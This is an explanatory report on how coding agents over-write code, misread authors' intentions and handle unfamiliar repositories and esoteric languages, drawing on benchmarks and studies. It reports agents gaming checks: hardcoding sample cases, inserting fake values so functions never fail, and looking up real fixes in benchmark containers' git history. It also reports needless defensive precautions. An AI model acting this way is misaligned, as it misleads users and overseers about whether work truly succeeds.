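Agents may write more code than a task needs partly because models imitate production code. Commercial programs handle many errors because outages are expensive, and popular libraries have many options because they have many kinds of users. A model that learned from such code could easily write a training script the same way. But imitation can't account for all of the excess. The repositories in Orlanski and colleagues' comparison include 115 with more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, the sort of code a model would learn to imitate, and they are less than half as verbose as the agents' code. Imitation explains error handling better than it explains duplication.

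Differences among models also suggest that the public code they were trained on isn't the only cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 come from the same company and ran in the same harness, yet one took needless precautions five times as often as the other. Orlanski and colleagues found that erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5 but rose from 0.70 to 0.76 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Since these models were probably trained on much the same public code, the later stages of training are a plausible cause, though nobody outside the companies can check.

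Much of that later training rewards code for passing tests, whatever its length. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, finds that rewards for generating code from a description share a basis in functional correctness. Sometimes a longer solution even gets a higher reward than a short one. For example, a test that checks whether the training script runs to the end would fail the five-line loop and pass the longer version that throws away a fifth of the data. A user replying to Karpathy's post about models' fear of exceptions described models inserting fake values so that a function could never fail. Karpathy and the LessWrong post *Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing* both blame reinforcement learning. This explanation is plausible, but neither tested it.

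The training algorithm can also favor length. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens. If the penalty is 1, each token of a 100-token answer gets 0.01 and each token of a 1,000-token answer gets 0.001, so the training discourages long wrong answers less. Kadam finds it plausible that this contributes to verbose code, but points out that the research behind it didn't look at code quality. Kadam also knows of no one who has measured whether models that reason at greater length write longer programs.

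*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) provides the best evidence that rewards matter. The researchers introduced small faults into correct solutions to 400 programming problems, so they knew the smallest possible repair. Strong models, including GPT-5.5, often fixed the fault but rewrote much more than necessary. Training on examples of minimal repairs taught a model to handle the kinds of fault it had seen. Reinforcement learning carried over better to new kinds and preserved the model's other abilities. A suitable reward can therefore reduce one kind of excess, though this doesn't prove that the lack of such a reward caused it.

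Graders may also have favored thoroughness. Companies train models partly on judgments, made by people or other models, of which answer is better. Research that Kadam cites found that much of the apparent improvement from this kind of training came from longer answers. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), models graded the same code more favorably when its variable names were as little as two characters longer. But not every model favors length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models padded answers, mostly unrelated to programming. Three favored the padding, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude favored the shorter versions. The developers in Luo and colleagues' study disliked excess, so graders like them would have discouraged it. This explanation is a guess, because we don't know which graders the companies used for code, and it is weaker than the explanation from test-based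 rewards.

### microGPT and the thousand lines

The Decoder reported that in January 2026 Karpathy said models would write an inefficient construction of 1,000 lines, then cut it to 100 as soon as he asked. He has also described a case in which agents couldn't remove the excess.

The other case was microGPT. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026), published in February, presented a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains and runs a small GPT without any libraries. The file includes the tokenizer, the optimizer and the code that computes gradients. "I cannot simplify this any further," Karpathy wrote. He spoke about the project on 20 April at *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), an event held by the investment firm Sequoia. In the edited transcript he posted, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), he recalled repeatedly asking a model to simplify the program further. "The models hate this. They can't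 do it," he said, and the task felt "outside the RL circuits", his term for the abilities that reinforcement learning has exercised. He guessed that the training had no reward for aesthetics, or not a good enough one. By then he trusted agents with far more of his work than he had in October, so he was not complaining about the tools of 2025.

The two requests sound alike, but a 1,000-line program that could be written in 100 lines contains a lot of code that can be removed. The results with GPT-5.5 are consistent with this. When the prompt listed the patterns to avoid, the erosion of its code dropped below the average for human repositories and its verbosity came close to theirs. However, its code was also correct less often, with the share of stages that passed every test falling from 14.8% to 9.2%. A general request for quality may achieve less. In Kadam's own experiments, instructions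 to write good code left complexity almost unchanged when the model had a single attempt, and increased the number of issues an automatic checker found.

A program near its minimum has no such slack. To shorten it further, someone has to see that one mechanism can do the work of two, or find a simpler way to express the whole algorithm. In the January case, Karpathy typically suggested the simpler approach himself. The 100-line result would also resemble many existing programs, whereas very few people have written a complete GPT in 200 lines without libraries. Karpathy wrote several of the closest precedents.

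Success is also harder to check, because tests can show that a shorter program still works but not that it is easier to understand. A reward for fewer characters would encourage one-letter variable names. Kadam's review found that models often exploit a single automatic measure of quality, in some cases by producing trivial code. Karpathy thinks nothing fundamental prevents labs from training models to write simpler code, and that they just haven't done it yet. Zhu and colleagues' result is encouraging, but the smallest repair of a known fault is much easier to define than the simplest way to write a GPT.

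Karpathy didn't name the models in this anecdote or publish their attempts. He also didn't say whether he gave them an earlier draft or the finished file, and if it was the finished file, they failed at something he couldn't do either.

### Whether unusual code makes it worse

Agents write too much code in general. Luo and colleagues used maintained open-source projects, and Orlanski and colleagues' tasks include a fairly conventional tool for searching code. Neither compared familiar code with unfamiliar code, so neither study shows whether agents add more unneeded code to an unfamiliar program like nanochat. The closest evidence is about complexity, which is different from unfamiliarity because a complex task can still be very common. Kadam describes a comparison by Paul and colleagues in which models' Java code had more smells than professional solutions, and the gap widened as the tasks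 became more complex.

There is better reason to think the same excess does more harm in unusual code. Programmers can skim past a needless check in an ordinary web application because it follows a convention they already know. In nanochat, a check for a case that the rest of the program rules out misleads students into thinking the case can occur. And because agents respond better to explicit instructions than to what the surrounding code implies, an author whose program depends on unusual assumptions has to spell out more of them. Karpathy complained about this too.

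## How agents misread what the author wants

An agent has to find out or guess whatever the author leaves out of a request. Authors leave out a lot, including details that seem too obvious to mention and project customs that nobody has written down. Agents tend to fill these gaps with likely assumptions. If they build on an assumption without checking it, the author may not notice until much later.

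### Payments matched by email

In his April 2026 talk, Karpathy gave an example from MenuGen, a small web app he had vibe coded. Users photograph a restaurant menu, and the app shows them pictures of the dishes. They sign up with a Google account and buy credits through the payment company Stripe, according to a transcript of the talk, *Andrej Karpathy* (2026). Google and Stripe each supply an email address. When somebody bought credits, the agent's code looked for an account whose Google address matched the Stripe address and tried to add the credits there.

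But the two addresses can differ. If a customer signs in with a personal address and pays with a work address, the payment doesn't match the account they signed in to, so the credits never reach it. If a second MenuGen account uses the work address, that account gets them instead. The usual solution is to give each account a permanent ID, attach it to the purchase, and read it back when the payment goes through. Karpathy called the agent's choice "such a weird thing to do".

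He didn't say which model he used or what he asked for. But any request to let users buy credits implies that the credits go to the person who paid. Few authors would think to write that down, and even fewer would add that a customer may have two addresses.

The mistake is also hard to catch, because most people probably use one address for both. If 5% of customers use two, the chance that ten test purchases by randomly chosen customers all work is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A developer who tries the app with a single address will never see the fault, and the agent's own tests won't reveal it if the agent invents a test customer with only one address.

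### Rules that nobody wrote down

In an established project, much of the information an agent lacks is about the project itself. The maintainers know why an odd-looking function exists and which behavior other programs depend on, but they may never have had a reason to write this down.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with people who had this kind of knowledge. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their repositories for five years on average. They completed 246 real tasks, nearly all of which were randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer. They had expected AI to shorten their tasks by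 24%, and afterward they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

The researchers looked into 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about the repository, though the evidence for this is the developers' own reports. The slowdown was also greater on tasks the developers knew well, but an expert who already works fast has less to gain from any tool, even one with full information about the project. Becker and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any one explanation, because the trial was too small to test them separately.

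The slowdown may no longer hold. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer), so both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. We can't tell from the experiment whether the newer tools understood the projects better or just did everything else faster.

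Two weeks later, METR (2026) published a review of the code itself. Four maintainers of three well-known Python projects judged 296 patches (proposed changes) by AI agents, without knowing who had written them. Most of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 tasks based on real issues in open-source projects. The maintainers also judged 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

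Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others were rejected for quality problems, such as wordy code or ignoring the project's standards. These categories don't distinguish misreading what the author wanted from ordinary bugs, so we can't tell how many rejections came from breaking unwritten rules. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

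### Assumptions that nobody checks

A wrong guess does little harm if the agent checks it before going on. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that agents often don't, in a post reproduced in a Hacker News thread started by bigwheels (2026). He said their mistakes had changed from syntax errors to subtle conceptual ones that a hasty junior developer might make. The most common problem was that models "make wrong assumptions on your behalf and just run along with them". They didn't ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies, or object when they should have. He still called agents a huge net improvement and found it hard to imagine going back to manual coding.

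Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, counted such errors. They collected 1,794 runs in which agents worked on 89 command-line tasks, using seven models in three harnesses. For each of the 1,184 runs that failed, they identified the error that determined the outcome. A model drafted each analysis, and two people checked it against the full record of the run. The most common of the nine categories was acting on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment, which accounted for 30.7% of the failures. Missing knowledge accounted for 24.0%, and neglect of an explicit requirement for 14.9%.

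In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository there. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign typically didn't appear until about step 16.

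In 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one mistake. Agents responded to at least one warning sign while recovery was still possible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

The annotators chose the decisive error after seeing the whole run, which can make an early mistake seem more important than it was. The models date from 2025, and many of the false assumptions were about the machine rather than the author's wishes. But one test in the study does bear on intent. The researchers used another model to predict, from the beginning of a run, whether it was already beyond recovery. Among runs with a false premise, the model caught 15% when given only the task's name and 32% when also given the requirements. So even an outside observer often can't see that a run is going wrong without knowing what the author asked for.

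### What an undetected mistake does to later work

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested what happens when an agent keeps going after a mistake. From the histories of 140 real Python repositories, they made 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request asked for a change that the project's developers had made, and the developers' tests served as hidden tests. The agent received each request in a new conversation and worked on the code it had left from earlier requests. Nobody told it whether the previous request had succeeded.

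The agents completed about 95% of requests when they started from verified human code. When ten agents worked through the chains, an average of only 51% ended with a program that passed every hidden test. Individual models averaged from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Much of this drop follows from the number of requests. An agent that has a 95% chance of completing each request, independent of the others, has a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% chance of completing twenty without a miss. In the experiment, 39% of chains had no missed requests or broken tests. Agents also recovered poorly from failures. They eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed, and a request failed about twice as often if an earlier one had left the program broken. Some of these later requests were harder, but when agents attempted the same requests on the developers' code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage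 points less often, so the broken code also contributed to the failures.

Cuadron and Gupta found that agents build on verified agent code nearly as well as on human code. They had agents retry each request until their code passed the hidden tests, then compared how often the next request succeeded on that code and on the developers' own. Starting from agent code lowered success by one point on average, and by 3.6 points for the worst-affected model. Shaswat Patel, Hou and colleagues found larger gaps, so the size of the difference probably depends on the tasks and on how thoroughly the tests check the code.

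The agents couldn't reliably verify code themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta asked them whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right 53% of the time. Some models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while others rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Telling the agents only that verification had failed helped more. With one such message and one chance at repair after each failed request, they completed 59% of chains instead of 51%. For the two models tested on this, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of messages that didn't name them.

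Cuadron and Gupta say that their benchmark measures whether code passes fixed tests, not whether it does what the user intended. The requests were unusually explicit, at about 600 words each, and three families of models had checked them against the hidden tests. Yet all but one model failed most often by breaking something the request hadn't mentioned. Nearly every request implies that everything else should keep working.

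### Requirements the agent has in writing

Agents also miss what the author has asked for in writing. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building, extending or improving other agents. For the 20 building and extending tasks, the coding agent received a written requirement and two sample cases. The researchers then tested its work on six hidden cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the samples left out. The best average scores were 19.1 out of 100 for building a new agent and 31.6 for extending an existing one.

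Many coding agents worked toward the samples instead of the requirement. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 in development, where only the two samples counted, but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the two samples written directly into its code. In eight of the ten extension tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted, the finished version still violated a requirement even though the feedback had named it.

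Some of the low scores have causes other than misreading. In 58% of the hidden-case runs that the researchers traced, the newly built agent produced no valid result, usually because it crashed or ran out of time. Scores also varied a lot by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, got 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at the same task. The main comparison didn't include any of Anthropic's models.

### Writing the rules down

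Many repositories now contain an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, meant to give the agent the missing rules. The harness puts this file into the context window. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files with four agents on 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories.

| Instruction file | Average change in success rate | p-value |
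|---|---|---|
| Written by the project's developers | +2.4% | 0.21 |
| Generated by the agent | −2% | 0.37 |

Either change could easily be due to chance. In the direct comparison, the developers' files did better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The files also made the agents take more steps, which raised costs by over 20% on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents* (2026) likewise found no measurable gain in correctness on three Python repositories, though it couldn't rule out a gain of less than 10 to 15 percentage points. Supplying context selectively did reduce wasted runs of the full test suite.

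Neither result means that agents ignore the files. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents followed the instructions well, but that the popular overviews of a repository's structure didn't help. Their experiment was also a poor test of unwritten conventions. A model had already turned each task into a detailed specification, which removed much of the vagueness that an instruction file could have cleared up, and tests rarely check whether a change follows a project's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers use the files for requirements the README doesn't cover, such as unusual conventions. One example would be a note that nanochat's optimizers average the gradients. Luo and colleagues' finding that agents respond better to explicit limits than to clues in the code supports this advice.

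Karpathy, however, wrote in January that the bad assumptions and the other problems persisted despite "a few simple attempts" to fix them in CLAUDE.md. He didn't publish the instructions. Authors can only write down the rules they think of, and a CLAUDE.md file for MenuGen would have needed one about customers with two addresses. A general instruction to check assumptions covers more cases, but the agent still has to recognize that it is making an assumption.

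### Planning first and asking questions

Many coding tools have a plan mode, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it edits anything. Karpathy wrote that things got better in plan mode, and in the April talk he advised also working out a very detailed specification with the agent while the human stays in charge of the design. He could have caught the MenuGen mistake in seconds if the plan had included "match purchases to accounts by email", but a vaguer step such as "add the credits to the user's account" would have hidden it.

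Some evidence suggests that preparation helps. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Agents that gathered more context before editing and did more testing succeeded more often on the same tasks. This is only a correlation, which could arise because stronger models also prepare more carefully.

Wang and colleagues varied the instructions on two of their building tasks, with three attempts per condition. In one condition, they prescribed a design, specifying the components and how they connect. In another, they told the agent to write extra test cases and test its work from end to end.

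| Instruction | PDF translation | Slide generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| Prescribed design | 40.4 | 7.4 |
| Write more cases and test | 48.9 | 31.2 |

Testing raised the score by almost ten points, which is within the variation between attempts, but the prescribed design clearly didn't help and may have done harm. People normally use plan mode to correct a plan the agent has proposed, so this result is weak evidence about how well plan mode works. Sample cases made a much bigger difference. Providing two instead of none raised the scores by 34.3 points on PDF translation and 29.3 on slides, though providing two more didn't improve PDF translation and lowered the score on slides. Perhaps a sample shows what the author wants more clearly than a design does, even if agents then rely on it too much.

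A person unsure what the author wants would often ask. In an analysis of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that people used open-source issues to work together, often through long exchanges. An agent that sees only the written issue has less to go on than a human contributor who could ask the maintainers.

Whether an agent should ask a question depends on how much time a wrong guess would waste. If answering takes the author one minute and a wrong guess wastes 30, the agent should ask whenever the chance of being wrong is above 1 in 30. If the mistake stays hidden until other code depends on it and then takes ten hours to undo, the threshold falls to 1 in 600. An agent should therefore ask readily about payments and hardly ever about variable names. But it has to know that it is guessing, and the MenuGen agent may never have realized that matching by email was a choice. The agents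 that judged finished code little better than chance may not be much better at spotting their own doubtful assumptions. Frequent questions would also bring back Karpathy's complaint about typing.

### Whether misreading depends on novelty

MenuGen was ordinary web code. Many sites combine a login with payments, and permanent user IDs are the standard way to connect the two. The agent didn't use this common solution, even though it was the right one. Karpathy's explanation for nanochat can't account for this mistake, because there the agents pushed a common solution, DDP, on a program he had deliberately written without it.

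Agents also fail on familiar code. Mehtiyev and Assunção found twelve small tasks in Django, SymPy and Matplotlib, three well-known Python projects, that all 19 agents failed. Each task needed at most ten changed lines in a single file. The best agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten of the twelve cases. Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on high-resolution screens. In one of the bugs, it also saved the doubled value with the figure, so the resolution went from 200 to 400 to 800 with each save and reload. The correct fix takes three lines, but it requires knowing that Matplotlib keeps the original value elsewhere.

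Mehtiyev and Assunção blame gaps in domain knowledge and in reasoning about how a project's parts fit together. But some of the twelve tasks may be faulty, and an agent isn't at fault for missing a requirement that exists only in a hidden test. OpenAI warns that benchmark tests can be too strict because their authors wrote them to check one particular change, and it mentions similar problems in SWE-bench Verified.

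Knowing the code in advance didn't clearly help either. Cuadron and Gupta found that three Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of the changes sampled from the study's repositories almost word for word. The models didn't complete measurably more chains in the repositories they had memorized, but the estimates are uncertain by 12 to 18 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

There is still good reason to expect agents to misread requests more often in unusual code, because their usual assumptions are more often wrong there. Suppose a request leaves 20 decisions open. If the agent guesses each one correctly 98% of the time in a conventional program, the chance of at least one wrong guess is 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33. If it is right only 90% of the time in an unusual program, the chance is 1 − 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.88. The agent is equally careful in both cases, but its defaults suit the unusual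 program less well. These numbers are invented, and none of these experiments varied how unusual the code was while keeping the requests equally clear. If this reasoning is right, training on more unusual code would improve an agent's guesses, but an agent that doesn't check them would still make mistakes like the one in MenuGen.

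## How agents perform on repositories and languages they have not seen

If agents struggled with nanochat because code like it was rare in their training, they should do worse on any rare code than on common code of equal difficulty. Matching difficulty is hard because unusual programs are often difficult too, so a low score on one may have nothing to do with rarity. A fair test would keep the task and grading the same and change only how familiar the code is.

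"Unseen" can also mean either absent from the training data or unlike most of it. A startup's private billing system may be missing from every training set and still resemble thousands of public ones, so the patterns a model has learned would mostly suit it. Nanochat was new when Karpathy tried agents on it, but his complaint about them concerned its unusual structure. Most experiments compare code in a model's training data with code outside it, and only a few test very unusual code.

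### Remembered answers

Many models have a score on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The agent receives the text of an issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and its changes must pass the tests that came with the real fix. The tasks come from a dozen popular Python repositories, whose issues and fixes were public long before companies trained today's models. The models' training data may therefore include the benchmark's tasks or answers, which researchers call contamination.

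Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested for memorization by giving models only the text of an issue, without the project's code, and asking which file contained the bug. The models were right up to 76% of the time. They could have given some of those answers without having memorized the benchmark, because an issue may name the faulty function, and anyone who knows Django could say where that function is. But according to a summary in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), performance dropped on issues from outside SWE-bench, which suggests that the models had learned the SWE-bench projects unusually well.

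OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more direct check. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way. All three reproduced the real fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, wrote out the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have given hints, another model checked for leaks in the conversations that most strongly suggested a model had seen the task before.

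Cuadron and Gupta found no measurable benefit from memorization in the repositories that Claude models had memorized. But memorization helps when hidden tests require something the issue doesn't mention. One Django task requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which is not explicitly requested in the problem statement. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from around Django 4.1 in its reasoning and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

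OpenAI had engineers audit 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently. The engineers found that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Yet Morph, a company that sells services for coding agents, lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. That leaves 25 failures, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have remembered the fixes or be good at guessing what a project's developers would do, or the audit may have been too strict. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is weak evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar code.

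### Familiar projects in disguise

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closest to a fair test. They took the projects in SWE-bench Verified and changed how the code looks without changing what it does. They rephrased each issue, replaced the project's own names, shuffled the order of functions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug in an equivalent form. For example, Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" would then become "Ledger" in other names too. The agent works with the new names while a program translates its commands back, so the original tests still apply. For the shuffled and rewritten code, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken.

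| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 of those tasks | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.27% | 17.27% |

Gemini's 300 tasks were the ones with the strongest signs of contamination, so its larger drop isn't comparable with the others.

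Most of the drop came from the new names, which on their own lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. None of the other changes lowered them by more than 3.4 points. The agents also took more actions with the new names. For the two models whose actions Chen and colleagues broke down, over 80% of the additional actions went into exploring the project rather than editing or testing it. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, and it submitted the same patch both times.

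Familiarity was therefore worth something, but the models kept roughly three quarters to nine tenths of their successes without it.

Even this drop may not come entirely from lost familiarity, because names carry meaning. A programmer who has never used Django can guess that a `QuerySet` is a set of results from a query, but `LedgerSuite` would mislead them. Chen and colleagues checked for this using the 110 newer tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent issues. All of these tasks appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks with the disguise and 19 without it, which suggests that the disguise doesn't make a task harder in itself. But the result isn't conclusive. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. A similar drop here would be fewer than five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

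Chen and colleagues gave Django's conventional structure unfamiliar names, whereas nanochat has an uncommon structure behind familiar names such as `ddp`. An agent that relies on names to navigate would search longer in the renamed Django code and might stop searching too soon in nanochat.

### Fresh tasks and private code

Benchmarks such as SWE-rebench address contamination by using issues created after the model was trained. In the same harness, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of the newer tasks. Nobody matched the two sets for difficulty, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. New issues can also come from old projects, so a model may have trained on much of the code even if it never saw the solution.

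Private repositories are a stricter test. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held back for later checks, and 276 come from the commercial code of 18 startups, which Scale AI obtained through partnerships. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licenses, which the researchers hoped would discourage companies from training on the code. The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, and their real solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. People rewrote the task descriptions and added lists of requirements, so agents have to guess less about what the author wanted.

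The first results, from autumn 2025, were low on both sets of tasks, especially the private commercial ones. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the commercial ones, while GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%.

Later scores are harder to compare because the test conditions changed. Scale's leaderboard now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public tasks, almost 19 points above its first score. Some runs on the leaderboard had a limit of 50 turns and others 250. Morph compares the new public score with the old commercial one, so GPT-5 appears to lose 27 points on private code. Much of that difference probably comes from how the researchers ran the model.

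Morph's table, which dates from September 2026, includes four models that Scale ran on both sets in a newer harness, mini-swe-agent:

| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | −10.0 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 | −4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 | −15.7 |

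All four did worse on the commercial tasks, although the difference for Opus 4.6 is within the margin of error. They still solved between 43% and 52% of tasks in code that had never been public, which shows that agents can handle some projects they don't remember.

The table also can't show that unfamiliarity caused the drop, because the commercial tasks come from different repositories and nobody matched them for difficulty. Scale Labs found that every model scored below 10% on some public repositories, while certain models exceeded 50% on others. A different mix of projects could therefore produce a ten-point gap even if no model had seen any of them.

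The public scores may also be too high. Morph describes a March 2026 report that SWE-bench Pro's containers included each project's full history, where an agent could look up the real fix. The person who filed the report found that Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 21% of 100 tasks when run in mini-swe-agent. The harness's maintainers closed the issue within a week, but Scale hasn't said whether its runs used the corrected version.

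The public set has other faults. OpenAI recommended it in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, after finding that contamination was much rarer there. OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Scale released a smaller set of 642 validated tasks in September.

By then the best public scores were far higher than those in the table. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89.9% on the public tasks in its developer's own harness, but Scale's commercial leaderboard has no entry for it. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the strongest current models still score lower on private code.

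### Eighty problems in strange languages

Unusual programming languages allow a different comparison, because the problem can stay the same while the code changes completely. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) used 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. Sharma and Chopra then asked for solutions in five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles and rarely use for work. All five languages can express the same algorithms as Python.

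In Brainfuck, the best known, the memory is a long row of cells that hold numbers, and a pointer marks the current cell. There are eight commands. They move the pointer one cell right or left (`>` and `<`), raise or lower the number there (`+` and `-`), read or print a character (`,` and `.`), and mark the start and end of a loop that runs until the current cell is zero (`[` and `]`). To add the number in cell 5 to the number in cell 0, starting from cell 0, a programmer would write:

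```
>>>>>[-<<<<<+>>>>>]
```

The program moves to cell 5, subtracts one, moves back to cell 0 and adds one, repeating this until cell 5 reaches zero. One missing `<` would put the sum in the wrong cell. Befunge-98 lays a program out on a grid that execution can cross in several directions. Whitespace ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs are written as dialogue in a play.

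The five models in this first study had the language's documentation in their prompts, and in some conditions they saw the interpreter's output and could revise their programs up to five times. GPT-5.4 xhigh had the highest score in any language, solving nine of 80 problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98. It solved at most five in Brainfuck and none in Whitespace. No model solved a problem outside the easiest quarter. Including three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

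These results seemed to show that models can barely program in unfamiliar languages. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six agents on the same 80 problems, but dropped the fifth language, Unlambda, because its interpreter was slow. Each agent had one long session per language, in which it could write files, keep them from one problem to the next, and run its programs without limit. It could make three submissions per problem. Each submission was run on six hidden tests, and the agent learned only how many had passed. A problem counted as solved if one submission passed all six.

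| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 79.6% |
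| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 78.2% |

GPT-5.4 xhigh failed almost completely in the first study but later solved all but one of 320 problems. The model had not changed, so most of its earlier failures came from how it had to work and are not evidence of a fixed limit on what it can do with unfamiliar code.

The six agents differ by only 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified (the last column), but by 88.4 points on the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of GPT-5.4 xhigh on ordinary Python issues, yet it solved only two of the 80 problems in the Shakespeare language, while GPT-5.4 solved them all. SWE-bench scores are therefore a very poor guide to how an agent will perform on an unusual project.

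### Writing a program that writes the program

The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly. Nothing in their instructions suggested this technique, which is called metaprogramming.

A small invented example shows why this helps:

```python
pointer = 0

def move_to(cell):
    global pointer
    step = cell - pointer
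    pointer = cell
    return ">" * step + "<" * -step

def add(source, target):
    return (move_to(source) + "[-" + move_to(target)
            + "+" + move_to(source) + "]")
```

Here `add(5, 0)` produces the line of Brainfuck shown earlier. The function `move_to` keeps track of the pointer and prints the right number of arrows, so the agent never has to count them. The agent can build multiplication from `add` and decimal printing from simpler functions, then reuse them all in later problems. If a function has a bug, the agent corrects it once and generates the program again. The remaining difficulty is designing an algorithm in Python, which these models do very well.

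On one early problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program by hand, which failed the hidden tests. The agent then wrote a Python script that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed all six tests.

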